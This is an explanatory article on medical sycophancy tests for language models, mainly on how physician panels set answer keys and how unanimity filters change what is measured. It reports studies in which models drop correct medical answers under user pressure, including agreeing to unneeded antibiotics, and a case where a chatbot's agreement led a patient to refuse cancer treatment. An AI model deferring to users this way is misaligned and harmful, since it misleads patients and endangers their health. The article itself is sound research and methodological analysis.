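# Restricting medical sycophancy tests to questions on which every physician agrees

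## How a medical sycophancy test works and why it needs physicians

In AI research, sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view when the evidence gives no reason to. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When discussing health, a user may name a diagnosis, ask for a drug or play down a symptom, and a sycophantic model goes along with it. Researchers measure this with medical questions, each paired with an answer that the test counts as right. Physicians usually have to supply or check those answers, and they do not always agree. Some test builders therefore keep only the questions on which every physician gave the same answer. This makes the answers easier to trust but also changes what the test measures.

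Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes a very plain case. Researchers first confirmed that five models could match brand-name drugs to their generic names, including Tylenol to acetaminophen. They then told the models that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note advising people to take acetaminophen instead. The GPT models complied with all 50 requests of this kind. The most resistant model, a version of Llama built to withhold medical advice, still complied with 42% of them. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the result, since every model had already matched the two names.

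*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Joe Riley, a man with leukaemia whose chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. He refused the treatment until it was too late, and died of the cancer.

### A settled question and an unsettled one

A sycophancy test is made up of items. Each item consists of a question or scripted conversation, the user's pressure, and an answer key, which is the answer or stance that the test counts as right. In the usual design, the model answers the question, the user objects without offering new evidence, and a grader compares the model's second answer with the key.

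A user with a viral cold might want antibiotics. The correct answer is that they won't help, because antibiotics act on bacteria, not viruses. Suppose the model gives this answer, and the user replies that antibiotics cleared up every cold he has had before. This isn't evidence that they work, since colds clear up without treatment. If the model now agrees that a course of antibiotics is reasonable, it has abandoned a correct answer without any evidence against it.

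*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models in scripted conversations of this sort, with antibiotics for viral infections among the topics. The user states the unsafe belief in the first turn, appeals to personal experience in the second, then cites friends and family, then outside articles, and finally demands agreement. Across all topics, the models agreed with the unsafe belief in 5.9% of first answers, 58.5% of answers after the appeal to personal experience, and 75.7% by the fifth turn. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated patient press for antibiotics for viral sinusitis over ten exchanges. The 19 models gave in during 37.9% of these encounters, although each model's instructions included the relevant guideline.

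The sinusitis case also shows why the words "without new evidence" matter, and why the script must keep the clinical facts the same as the pressure increases. The patient has had symptoms for eight days, with no fever and no relapse. The guideline reserves antibiotics for symptoms that last ten days or more, for severe illness, and for patients who improve and then get worse. If the patient mentioned a relapse halfway through the conversation, the model would have a good reason to change its answer, and it would be wrong to count the change as sycophancy.

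Suppose a brain scan ordered for another reason shows that a patient has a small aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of an artery, that has not burst. A burst aneurysm can kill or disable. Surgeons can close it off beforehand, but the procedure can cause a stroke. For many small aneurysms, these risks are similar enough that one competent specialist advises treatment and another advises repeat scans. Suppose the model recommends repeat scans, then switches to treatment when the user insists that treatment is safer. As in the example about the cold, the model has changed its answer even though the user supplied no clinical fact. But here it is much harder to say that the model has switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

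(The wording of the objection matters here too. A patient who says that she could not live with the worry has told the model something that properly bears on the choice. A patient who only repeats that treatment is safer has not.)

### Counting the changes

The basic measure is the deference rate, which is the share of items on which the model switches to the user's view although the user gave no new evidence. Manoranjan and colleagues tested nine models, including the recent Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 1,391 diagnostic cases in which a simulated patient pressed a mistaken belief without adding symptoms. The models adopted the patient's belief in 23.2% of conversations, which counts as deference. In another 19.5%, they dropped their leading diagnosis for one the patient had never mentioned. This is instability, a different fault that may be just as dangerous to a patient. When the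 simulated patient voiced mild doubt without naming a diagnosis, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. These changes aren't deference either, because the patient had offered no diagnosis to adopt.

Some apparent deference is also accidental. A model that picks at random among the wrong options of a multiple-choice question will sometimes pick the user's. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, estimate how often this happens from the answers that change to an option nobody suggested, and subtract it from the score. The correction matters mainly for very small models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it lowers the score only from 0.23 to 0.22.

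Published sycophancy rates are hard to compare because they have different denominators. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) count only the conversations in which the first answer was correct. The five models they tested gave in to a single challenge in 6.99% of these. Joy and Farhan count every conversation and press the model four times, which gives the 75.7% above. The two studies also used different models, questions and graders, so the gap between their rates does not mean that their findings about sycophancy conflict.

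The deference rate can be computed from the model's first answer, the user's view and the model's second answer, so it needs no answer key for either the aneurysm or the cold. Judging whether the change in answer did harm does require a key.

### Harmful and useful changes

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, brought this distinction into the study of sycophancy. They put 500 mathematics problems and 500 medical questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and graded each first answer against the key. In the next prompt, they argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong. They called changes from right to wrong "regressive" (harmful) and changes from wrong to right "progressive" (useful). The models changed their answers in 58.19% of cases, usefully in 43.52% and harmfully in 14.66%.

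Those totals show three useful changes for every harmful one, but the ratio differs sharply by subject. Adding up the counts that Fanous and colleagues report for each model gives 4,853 useful and 531 harmful changes in mathematics, against 1,826 useful and 1,719 harmful in medicine. Nearly half the changes in medicine made the answer worse. The models are old by now and the rates will have changed, but a single figure for "sycophancy" would not have shown this difference between subjects.

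The two kinds of change look the same in the transcript, because in both the model gives an answer, the user disagrees, and the model switches to the user's view. Graders can tell which answer was right only from the answer key, so a key error, an item whose answer key is medically wrong, can make a harmful change count as a useful one. If the key for the cold mistakenly called for antibiotics, a model that advised against them would at first be marked wrong. If it then gave in to the user's demand, the test would record a useful change, while a model that stood its ground would get no credit. Under the rule of counting only conversations with a correct first answer, the test would exclude the sound model on that item and keep a model that began with the bad advice.

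The aneurysm question is a harder problem than an error in the answer key. If neither option is medically wrong, a key that marks one as correct will label some changes of answer harmful and others useful without a medical reason.

### Why the key needs physicians

The mathematics half of *SycEval* uses problems from scripts that generate each answer along with its question. No script does this for medicine, so test builders take their answer keys from licensing exams, public health websites or clinical guidelines, or have a language model write the items. In each case, someone with medical training has to judge whether the answer is correct for the patient described and whether the view the user will argue for is wrong.

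Physician review changes some kinds of test material much more than others. Ping and colleagues took 500 questions and answers from websites of the US National Institutes of Health, had a language model write a plausible false claim against each answer, and gave the claims to a licensed physician. Seven failed, and the team replaced those questions. An emergency physician on the team of Manoranjan and colleagues read 350 of their cases and found seven in which a supposedly unrelated disease was closer to the evidence than intended. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of the values behind models' clinical choices, physicians reviewed 110 dilemmas written by a language model, rejected 60 and edited 24, leaving only 26 unchanged. That study does not measure sycophancy, and dilemmas are harder to write than factual questions, but the aneurysm item is closer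 to those dilemmas than to a question about the symptoms of a named disease.

One physician may be too few to review the test. For *MedPRESS*, a single physician reviewed the expected stance for all 600 cases and agreed with every one. This result is believable because Joy and Farhan had limited their topics to matters of clear public health consensus. But a single reviewer can only catch mistakes, since showing that competent physicians disagree requires at least two.

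### Two ways to settle the key

A panel is the group of physicians who review the test items. Suppose all five members of a panel say that the patient with a cold should not have antibiotics, but three would watch the aneurysm and two would treat it. A simple way to turn these answers into a key is a majority vote, which keeps both items and makes "watch" the key for the aneurysm. The unanimity filter instead keeps an item only if every panel member gave or endorsed the same answer, so it keeps the cold item and removes the aneurysm item.

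The candidate pool is the set of items before filtering, and the retained set is what remains afterwards. A disputed item is one on which panel members gave different answers, for any reason. On every retained item, a majority vote would have produced the same key as the unanimous panel, so the filter never corrects an answer and can make the test more reliable only by removing items.

*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) uses a strict rule of this kind, although it tests language-model agents on clinical cases, not sycophancy. Two senior physicians, with 35 and 41 years of experience, graded each case. A case entered the final dataset only if both passed it on every criterion and voted to keep it.

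Peng and colleagues offer a small comparison of the two rules, though with three AI judges grading finished conversations instead of physicians setting a key. Their main results use the majority vote. Counting a model as having given way only when all three judges said so left the ranking of the models almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.98), but this stricter rule removed no questions. The majority vote can also discard a minority judgment that physicians share. Two physicians who graded 95 of the conversations judged that the model had dodged the request in 5.3% and 10.5% of them, and one AI judge put the figure at 7.4%. The other two AI judges never used that label, so the majority vote reduced the figure to zero.

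The case against the unanimity filter grants it a benefit and then argues that the price is too high. It comes down to four claims:

1. The filter improves the answer key.
2. It favours easy items.
3. It removes the clinically uncertain items.
4. Models defer most on exactly those items.

If all four claims hold, restricting the test to the retained questions gives it a more reliable answer key but makes the measured deference rate too low, because the excluded questions are the ones on which models defer most. But any one of the claims could fail on its own. Physicians may disagree about a question because it is poorly worded, in which case the filter removes bad questions. Models may defer no more on uncertain questions than on settled ones, in which case the filter narrows the test without lowering the measured deference rate. A model may also find a question easy to answer but have difficulty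 defending its answer, so showing that the retained questions are easy does not show that models defer less on them.

The choice of questions probably matters. In the study by Ping and colleagues, deference varied more between questions than between models. The odds of a model giving way were about 16 times the average for a question one standard deviation above average in proneness to sycophancy, and 5.6 times the average for a model equally far above average. These data can't show which questions a panel would dispute, because the study required "a single verified answer" and excluded clinical decision-making. Christophe and colleagues chose exam questions for a similar reason, and Joy and Farhan kept to public consensus. The aneurysm case is unlikely to have qualified for any of these candidate pools, and a unanimity filter would probably remove little from them. The filter should have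 a larger effect on a pool drawn from ordinary practice, where patients ask unsettled questions as well as settled ones.

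## What it means that every physician agreed

A test builder can report that every physician agreed with the answer key after following any of five different procedures. The physicians may have answered separately and matched, approved an answer that somebody else had written, or discussed the case until nobody objected. There may have been only one physician. Or, before asking any physicians, the builder may have chosen topics on which none would disagree. All five procedures would probably produce the same key for the patient who wants antibiotics for a cold, but for the patient with a small aneurysm, the choice of procedure could change the key and even determine whether the item stays in the test.

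### Separate answers that match

In the most demanding procedure, each physician reads the case alone, without seeing the answer key, and writes down a diagnosis or a plan. The test builder then compares the answers. A match is unlikely to be luck, because an open question has many possible wrong answers and two people guessing would rarely give the same one.

In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) gave five chatbots 200 diagnostic cases, with and without a hint pointing to a wrong diagnosis. To set the answer key, two specialists in dental and jaw imaging had first diagnosed every case independently, with synonyms counted as the same diagnosis under rules fixed in advance. The specialists agreed on 193 cases and settled the other seven by discussion, and all 200 stayed in the test. Keeping only the cases on which both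 initially agreed would have removed those seven, or 3.5%.

Even here, the two specialists had some common ground before they began. Both had already reviewed the questions for accuracy, and 80 of the 100 images came from textbooks. If a textbook is wrong, two specialists who learned from it can give the same wrong answer even when neither sees the other's.

Physicians agree much less often about what to do for a patient. In *Widely Available Large Language Models Are Not a Reliable Source*, three residents and three shoulder surgeons chose treatment plans for 40 invented patients with a first shoulder dislocation. All six chose the same plan for only 6 of the 40 patients (15.0%). Six physicians have more chances to differ than two, but even the three surgeons alone agreed on only 32.5% of cases.

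The same study compared the physicians' broader treatment tendencies and found a shared one in 26 of the 40 cases (65.0%). A unanimity filter could therefore have kept anywhere from six to 26 of these cases, depending on how similar two plans must be to count as the same answer. Readers can learn little from a report of unanimous answers unless it states how similar the answers had to be.

### Approving an answer that is already there

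It is quicker to show physicians the question with its answer key and ask whether the key is right. *GPAgentBench-2K*, the clinical test in which two senior physicians both had to approve every case, worked roughly this way. Unanimous approval means that no reviewer saw a reason to object, which is useful evidence against gross errors, such as a dangerous dose or a diagnosis that does not fit the symptoms.

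The physicians' agreement is weaker evidence that they would have given that answer themselves. One reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one has seen. A physician who reads "repeat scans" beside the aneurysm case may look for reasons to support that answer. The risk is plausible, but reviewers do not accept everything they are shown. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, physicians rejected more than half of the dilemmas they read and corrected the labels naming the values at stake in 18 of the 50 they kept. To measure anchoring, a test builder would have to give the same items to some physicians with the answer key and to others without it.

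Whether every physician agrees can also depend on whether they are asked what they would do or whether a given answer is acceptable. In the aneurysm example, three of the five specialists would repeat the scans and two would treat. If all five were shown the key "repeat scans" and asked whether it is acceptable, the two who would treat might well say yes, because they know that competent colleagues do it. The item would then pass unanimously, but it might also have passed unanimously if the key had been "treat". A filter based on approval can therefore keep items that a filter based on separate answers would remove, and the votes alone would not reveal that the opposite key was just as acceptable.

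*Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a test of medical dialogue, avoids this confusion when scoring the diagnostic tests a model orders. Because there may be several defensible ways to manage a case, its physicians sorted each possible diagnostic test into "required", "acceptable" or "unexpected". A model gains points for required tests and loses points for unexpected ones, while acceptable ones don't affect its score. Similar labels in a sycophancy test would let its builder distinguish an answer that every physician considers necessary from one that every physician considers only acceptable.

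### Talking until nobody objects

Discussion can correct mistakes. If one physician overlooked a blood result and another points it out, both can settle on the better answer, and the final answer key is more reliable than either initial vote. But physicians may also agree after discussion because one of them stopped arguing without being persuaded.

In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) combined review with discussion. They used a language model to turn published case reports into multiple-choice questions, and 239 physicians then checked the material. One physician annotated each case and another inspected the annotations. If the inspector disagreed, the annotator revised the case until the two agreed. The physicians disagreed on 8.7% of cases and resolved all of these disagreements within two rounds of revision.

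The physicians validated 1,822 of the 1,869 sets of questions they received. This apparently very high agreement probably means that few cases contained obvious faults. It does not show how often two physicians working independently would have chosen the same answer, because the inspector read the annotations before judging them.

The physicians in *LiveClin* checked that each answer matched the published case report and that a reader could work it out from the information given. These are also narrower questions than which treatment is best, because two physicians could agree on both points and still think the hospital in the report had chosen the wrong drug.

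Physicians can agree because one outranks the other. In *LiveClin*, senior physicians were meant to inspect the annotators' work, and the annotators revised it. A junior physician who changes an answer because a chief physician dislikes it, without hearing any new evidence, shows the same behaviour that a sycophancy test is meant to detect in a model. How often this happened is unknown. The difference in rank may have been small for many pairs, since chief and associate chief physicians made up 38.2% of the inspectors and 26.3% of the annotators.

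Groups that discuss a case do not always end up agreeing. For *PrinciplismQA* (2025), a test of medical ethics, at least two experts reviewed the points that a good answer should contain. They disagreed on 274 of these points, and a panel discussion resolved 68.2% of the disagreements. Agreement reached through discussion is more credible when the record shows that other disagreements remained unresolved.

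A clinical team usually has to agree on something, because the patient needs a plan. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested sycophancy on 67 cases of unruptured aneurysm, using a multidisciplinary team's decisions as the reference. Yet the study describes the choice as one of "genuine equipoise", meaning that the evidence does not favour one option over another. The team's decision is a sensible reference point for testing whether a model's advice drifts when a patient sounds anxious. But the team could make that decision without believing the other option was wrong, so the decision alone does not justify an answer key that marks the other option as wrong.

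Test builders can keep the benefits of discussion and still learn how much physicians initially disagreed if they save the first votes. *Doctorina MedBench*, in which at least two physicians took part in reviewing each case, proposes keeping the annotations made before consensus and reporting the raw agreement in its future releases. Geduk and colleagues already did this, so readers can work out that a unanimity filter would have removed seven of their cases. For *LiveClin*, the best available substitute is the 8.7% of cases in which the inspector and the annotator disagreed.

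### When nobody can disagree

Joy and Farhan had a single reviewer for *MedPRESS*, so agreement was complete by definition. Even on a project with many physicians, each item may have had only one reviewer, because the physicians may have divided the items among themselves. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, has 2,500 cases and was built with the help of 141 physicians. Every case was reviewed by a physician other than the one who wrote it, but reviewers examined only 10 to 30% of one group of cases in depth and checked the content of about 80% of another. Despite the title, a panel did not vote on each case. The number that matters for a unanimity filter is how many physicians judged the same item, and for most of these cases that may be the writer and one reviewer.

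A test builder can also avoid disagreement by choosing only settled topics, as Joy and Farhan did when they kept to matters of clear public health consensus. The agreement behind the answers can then be broader than any panel's, since it may rest on guidelines that many specialists have examined. But that agreement is about the general rule, so someone still has to read each item to check that the rule applies to the patient described. "No antibiotics for viral sinusitis" is sound advice, but an item could accidentally describe a patient whose symptoms have lasted long enough to fall under the guideline's exception.

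The reported numbers also don't show whether a test builder chose only settled topics. If a panel rejects the aneurysm item, the builder can report that one item was dropped, but a builder who never writes that item can report that physicians approved everything, even though both tests leave out disputed questions.

### Agreement about the answer and agreement about the reply

Many sycophancy studies report high agreement between two people who read the same transcripts and judged what each model did. This agreement shows that the grading was consistent, but not that the answer key was right.

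Peng and colleagues had two clinicians read 95 conversations from *SycoEval-EM*, in which simulated patients demanded antibiotics, opioids or a brain scan. The clinicians judged whether the model had agreed to provide the treatment or scan. One said that it had in 45.3% of the conversations and the other in 44.2%, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.936. The answer key came from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against overused tests and treatments. If one of its recommendations had been wrong, the clinicians could still have agreed on which models disregarded it.

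Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for luck. Two people who label conversations at random will sometimes give the same label, and kappa asks how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If labels were assigned at random at each clinician's own rates, both clinicians would label 20.0% of conversations "gave in" and 30.5% "did not give in", so they would agree on 50.5% by chance. The reported kappa implies that they agreed on 92 of the 95 conversations, or 96.8%. That is 46.3 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 49.5, which gives a kappa of about 0.94.

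Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it depends on the number of possible labels. In the study by Geduk and colleagues, the two specialists who named diagnoses for the key matched on 96.5% of cases, with a kappa of 0.96. Two raters who marked 600 model replies as correct or incorrect matched on 95.7%, with a kappa of only 0.90. Kappa was lower for the replies, despite almost the same raw agreement, because raters choosing between two labels match by chance more often than raters choosing among dozens of diagnoses. Most of the 26 disagreements about replies concerned synonyms or related terms and had little to do with the medicine.

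Kappa can also be very low when physicians approve nearly everything. Suppose two reviewers each approve 95 of 100 keys, and 91 keys are approved by both. They agree on 92 keys, including one that both reject. But random approval at those rates would produce agreement on 90.5% of keys on average, so kappa is only 0.16. If both approve all 100, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

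A unanimity filter removes every question on which physicians disagreed, so agreement on the retained set is always 100%. A high kappa calculated on that set is therefore not evidence about the physicians. The informative figure to report is their agreement on the candidate pool, before the test builder drops any questions.

Agreement about replies can be much lower than in *SycoEval-EM*. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians to grade model answers to German medical flashcards. Their dataset, MedQADE, has 3,800 questions with five answers each. All ten physicians rated 200 of the questions, and the average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612, even though they could see the reference answer as they graded. The choice of questions partly explains this, because for four-fifths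 of them no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word, so the physicians often had to decide whether a different wording was close enough.

For the other 3,600 questions, Philipp and colleagues assigned two physicians each and set the label by simple majority. A tenth physician, who was not among the usual raters, stepped in when there was no majority. Physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge, and abstentions did not count as votes, so one physician's rating can settle a label if the other abstains. The physicians abstained more often on questions they found difficult, so the labels with the fewest votes will tend to be on the hardest questions.

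A panel setting an answer key would have to decide whether an abstention breaks unanimity. Under a strict unanimity filter, one abstention removes the question. If the test builder ignores abstentions, a question that four out of five specialists felt unable to answer could enter the test as unanimous.

Physicians can also agree on parts of a reply. Joy and Farhan describe HealthBench as a set of 5,000 health conversations graded against criteria that physicians wrote. A panel divided over the aneurysm might still agree unanimously on such a criterion, for example that a good reply should mention the risk of stroke from the procedure. That agreement would not settle whether the patient should have the procedure.

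### Which sycophancy tests use the filter

Limited searches of arXiv and PubMed found no medical sycophancy test that states a strict unanimity filter, though they may have missed one. There is therefore no known example from which to report panel size or the number of items dropped.

The comparison also includes *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which challenged ten models on diagnostic cases and questions about research abstracts, and *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that read medical images. The table shows where each study's answer key came from and what medical experts contributed.

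| Study | Source of the answer key | What medical experts reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Geduk and colleagues | Separate diagnoses by two specialists, then discussion | All 200 cases |
| *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* | Decisions of a multidisciplinary team | All 67 cases |
| Joy and Farhan | Public health guidance | All 600 expected stances (one physician) |
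| Peng and colleagues | Choosing Wisely recommendations | 95 finished conversations (two clinicians) |
| Ping and colleagues | US National Institutes of Health websites | The false claims (one physician) |
| Manoranjan and colleagues | Two existing sets of diagnostic cases | False beliefs in 350 cases (one physician) |
| Kim and colleagues | Two existing medical datasets | No panel reported |
| Yuan and colleagues | An existing set of medical images | The wording of the user's pressure |

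Some of these studies filtered their material, but for other reasons. Geduk and colleagues required both specialists to find the user's mistaken diagnosis in each case plausible, and revised or replaced it if they did not. This unanimity rule removed no cases. Yuan and colleagues filtered by the models' behaviour, keeping the pressure prompts that had made models give way in early trials. *GPAgentBench-2K* and *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* come closer, since two physicians had to approve each case, but neither measures sycophancy.

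Six of the eight studies in the table took their answer keys from existing datasets or published guidance, so exam writers, journal authors and guideline committees had mostly dealt with any disagreement among physicians before the sycophancy researchers began. Only Geduk and colleagues counted disputed items directly. They found seven in 200, which probably understates what a filter would remove from a broader pool, since most of their images were textbook examples. The shoulder study suggests that a filter would remove a much larger share of questions about treatment. Even a filter that required only a shared tendency would have removed 14 of the study's 40 cases.

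## How much unanimity improves the answer key

Physicians reject wrong answers more often than right ones, so requiring unanimity lowers the share of questions with wrong keys. The size of the drop depends largely on whether panel members tend to miss the same mistakes, which can't be determined from their votes. Calculating the gain also requires treating every key as either right or wrong. This suits the patient with a cold better than the patient with the aneurysm, for whom neither answer is a mistake.

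### Three reviewers who err independently

Suppose three physicians review a pool of 1,000 candidate items, of which 950 have a right key and 50 have a wrong one. Each physician has a 95% chance of endorsing a right key, since even a good reviewer sometimes misreads a case, and a 30% chance of endorsing a wrong one. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so a physician is no more likely to miss a wrong key because a colleague missed it.

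The probability that all three physicians agree with a correct key is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.857, so about 815 of the 950 correct keys remain. For a wrong key, the probability is 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30, or 0.027, so on average 1.35 of the 50 wrong keys remain. The share of wrong keys therefore falls from 5% of the candidate pool to about 0.17% of the retained set.

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. Let p be the share of keys that are right before the filter, a the probability that a reviewer endorses a right key, b the probability that a reviewer endorses a wrong one, and n the number of reviewers. The share of keys that are right after the filter is:

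p·aⁿ / (p·aⁿ + (1 − p)·bⁿ)

The formula divides the number of right keys that survive by the number of all keys that survive. The rule is simpler in odds, because each endorsement multiplies the odds that a key is right by a/b. In the example, a/b is about 3.2, so three endorsements raise the odds from 19 to 1 to about 603 to 1.

The result depends heavily on b, the chance that a physician agrees with a wrong key. If physicians who see the key agree with a wrong one half the time, requiring three of them to agree reduces the error rate among the remaining keys only to about 0.76%. If they answer separately without seeing the key, b should be much lower, but a, the chance that a physician agrees with a right key, would be lower too, so fewer right keys would remain.

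A test builder could instead keep an item only if at least two of the three physicians endorse its key. With the original numbers, this reduces key error to about 1.1% and keeps 95% of the pool, while unanimity keeps 82%. Moving from the two-out-of-three rule to unanimity removes about nine more wrongly keyed items per 1,000, along with about 129 correctly keyed ones. Whether unanimity is the better rule depends on which correctly keyed items it removes.

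These values of a and b are only illustrative, but a builder could estimate b by adding deliberately wrong keys and counting how often each physician approves them. The estimate would probably be too low, because the builder can plant only mistakes he recognises, which excludes any false belief he shares with the panel.

### Mistakes that physicians share

In practice, physicians' mistakes are not independent, because physicians with the same training can hold the same false belief. Suppose 25 of the 50 wrong keys reflect shared false beliefs, and each physician endorses those keys 95% of the time, as often as right keys. After three reviews, about 21 of these 25 keys remain, along with fewer than one of the other 25. Key error is then about 2.6%, 16 times as high as when all the mistakes were independent.

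| Reviewers who must all endorse the key | Key error if mistakes are independent | Key error if half the wrong keys reflect shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.52% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.17% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.6% |

Adding reviewers with the same training doesn't help filter out the mistakes they share. When physicians endorse a shared mistake as readily as a right answer, a/b is 1, and each new endorsement leaves the odds unchanged. The filter therefore removes these mistaken keys no faster than right ones. They make up 2.5% of the candidate pool and just under 2.6% of the retained set, however large the panel.

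Shared mistakes also weaken the case for unanimity over a two-out-of-three rule. When mistakes are independent, the error rate of the answer key under unanimity is about one-seventh of the rate under the looser rule. When half the wrong keys are shared mistakes, the error rate is 2.6% under unanimity and 3.1% under the looser rule, and unanimity still removes many more correct keys.

Adding a reviewer who doesn't hold the false belief would help much more than adding another who does. That reviewer might be a pharmacologist, a physician from a country with different guidelines, or someone who reads the original trials instead of relying on the textbook.

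A belief shared by most of a profession can be wrong. In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave drugs such as encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra heartbeats. Patients with these extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed the beats, so doctors had reason to expect that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared them with a placebo, and in 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because patients taking them were dying more often than patients on the placebo.

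A panel of cardiologists in 1985 might well have unanimously endorsed an answer key that recommended these drugs. A patient who objected to them would have been right, even without evidence, and a model that agreed with the patient would have failed the test. A trial was needed to expose the mistake, because polling more cardiologists would probably have produced more endorsements.

Wrong keys that reflect shared mistakes are hard to count in current tests, because a mistake that everyone makes produces no disagreement. Language models provide a loose analogy. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) sampled eight answers from one small model, Qwen3-8B, for each question in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. All eight answers matched on 746 questions, and on 100 of these (13.4%) the shared answer differed from the benchmark's key.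 Sampling one model eight times is more like asking one physician eight times than asking eight physicians, so the 13.4% does not estimate how often a unanimous human panel would be wrong. Some of the 100 may also be errors in the key.

An instruction to play devil's advocate didn't overturn any of the 746 unanimous answers. When Wang and colleagues also supplied documents arguing against the answer, the model abandoned between 14.0% and 26.5% of its wrong unanimous answers across three sets of questions, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. The documents helped to distinguish wrong answers from right ones, although the model kept most of its wrong answers.

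### How a wrong key distorts a sycophancy score

If the answer key is wrong, a user who argues against it may be right, and the test will penalize a model for accepting a correct objection.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025), an audit of MedCalc-Bench, describes an error that could have this effect. MedCalc-Bench tests how well models calculate clinical scores from patients' notes. For one item, the script that computed the answer key counted a value twice when adding up the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of how conscious a patient is, so the total was too high. MedCalc-Bench doesn't measure sycophancy, but a sycophancy test could reuse this item. If a model first gave the inflated total, then checked its sum and agreed when the user objected and stated the correct one, the test would record that the model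 gave way, and it would credit a model that defended the inflated total with resisting pressure.

The effect on the overall score is easy to calculate. Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, s the share of correctly keyed items on which the model gives way, and r the share of wrongly keyed items on which the test records that it gave way. Then:

observed rate = (1 − e)·s + e·r

If 5% of the keys are wrong (e), and the model gives way on 10% of items with correct keys (s) and 60% of items with wrong keys (r), the observed rate is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 12.5%. The wrong keys add 2.5 percentage points. In general, they add e × (r − s).

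The 60% is an assumption. r is plausibly larger than s, because a model should be more likely to agree with a user who is right. But when the key to a multiple-choice question is wrong, the user may be arguing for another wrong option, which would bring r closer to s and reduce the distortion.

With these numbers, the unanimity filter would lower the observed rate from 12.5% to about 10.1% if the reviewers' mistakes were independent, and to about 11.3% if half the wrong keys reflected shared mistakes. This assumes that the filter doesn't change s, which may be false if it removes the items on which models give way most. In a test of 200 items, a 10% rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so readers could easily miss a distortion of this size. A larger test would reduce the standard error but not the distortion.

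Wrong keys can also change the ranking of models. Suppose two models each give way on 10% of the correctly keyed items, but the first accepts correct objections 90% of the time and the second only 10% of the time. If 5% of the keys are wrong, the first model's measured sycophancy rate is 14% and the second's is 10%, so the model that responds better to correction looks more sycophantic.

Ping and colleagues counted only conversations in which the model's first answer matched the key, which limits the effect of wrong keys. Suppose a model's first answer matches 90% of the right keys but only 30% of the wrong ones. Wrong keys then make up about 1.7% of the conversations that count, down from 5%, and the observed rate is about 10.9%. This restriction should help more as models improve, because a more accurate model will seldom match a wrong key. It helps least when the model makes the same mistake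 as whoever wrote the key.

### How often medical answer keys are wrong

The size of the problem in a real test depends on the test's starting error rate. Audits of medical questions have found very different error rates, partly because they drew questions from different sources and counted different things as errors.

The most detailed physician review of MedQA appeared in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), which introduced Google's Med-Gemini models. Eighteen US primary care physicians re-reviewed the 1,273 test questions, with at least three assigned to each question. Each physician first answered without seeing the key, could choose more than one option, and reported whether the question referred to something missing, such as a figure or lab result. The physician then saw the key and could change the answer. A final answer that still excluded the keyed option counted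 as a vote that the key was wrong.

The researchers then drew committees of three from these ratings 1,000 times. On average, all three members judged that the key was wrong for 2.9% of questions, that information was missing for 3.8%, and that more than one option was right for 0.7%.

A key counted as an error only if all three physicians rejected it, whereas a unanimity filter removes a question if even one physician rejects its key. The 2.9% therefore leaves out any wrong key that at least one of the three accepted. When two votes out of three were enough to discard a question, the researchers discarded up to 20.9% of them. A filter that acted on a single objection would probably discard more.

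Some of the rejected keys may have been right. The reviewers were all primary care physicians, but the questions covered many specialties, and the reviewers spent an average of a little over four minutes on each. They may also have shared some of the exam writers' mistakes because they had the same background, and a vote among them would not reveal those mistakes.

Removing rejected questions changed Med-Gemini's accuracy very little. It rose from 91.1% to 91.8% when the researchers removed only the questions that whole committees had rejected, and to 92.9% when two out of three votes were enough to remove a question.

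Showing physicians the key had a much larger effect on the physicians themselves, raising the average overlap between their answers from about 50% to about 75%. Some presumably recognised a better answer than their own, while others may have deferred to the exam. The figures can't separate these explanations. In the Bayes formula, recognising a better answer raises a and makes the filter more useful, while deferring to the exam raises b and makes it less useful.

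*LLMEval-Med* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) had ten licensed physicians judge sampled items in their own specialties, and they rated only 70% of the MedQA items as factually correct. Much of the gap between this 30% failure rate and the 2.9% above is probably due to the method. Physicians who had to answer yes or no might have rejected a question for being ambiguous or out of date, whereas *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* counted ambiguity separately and required three votes.

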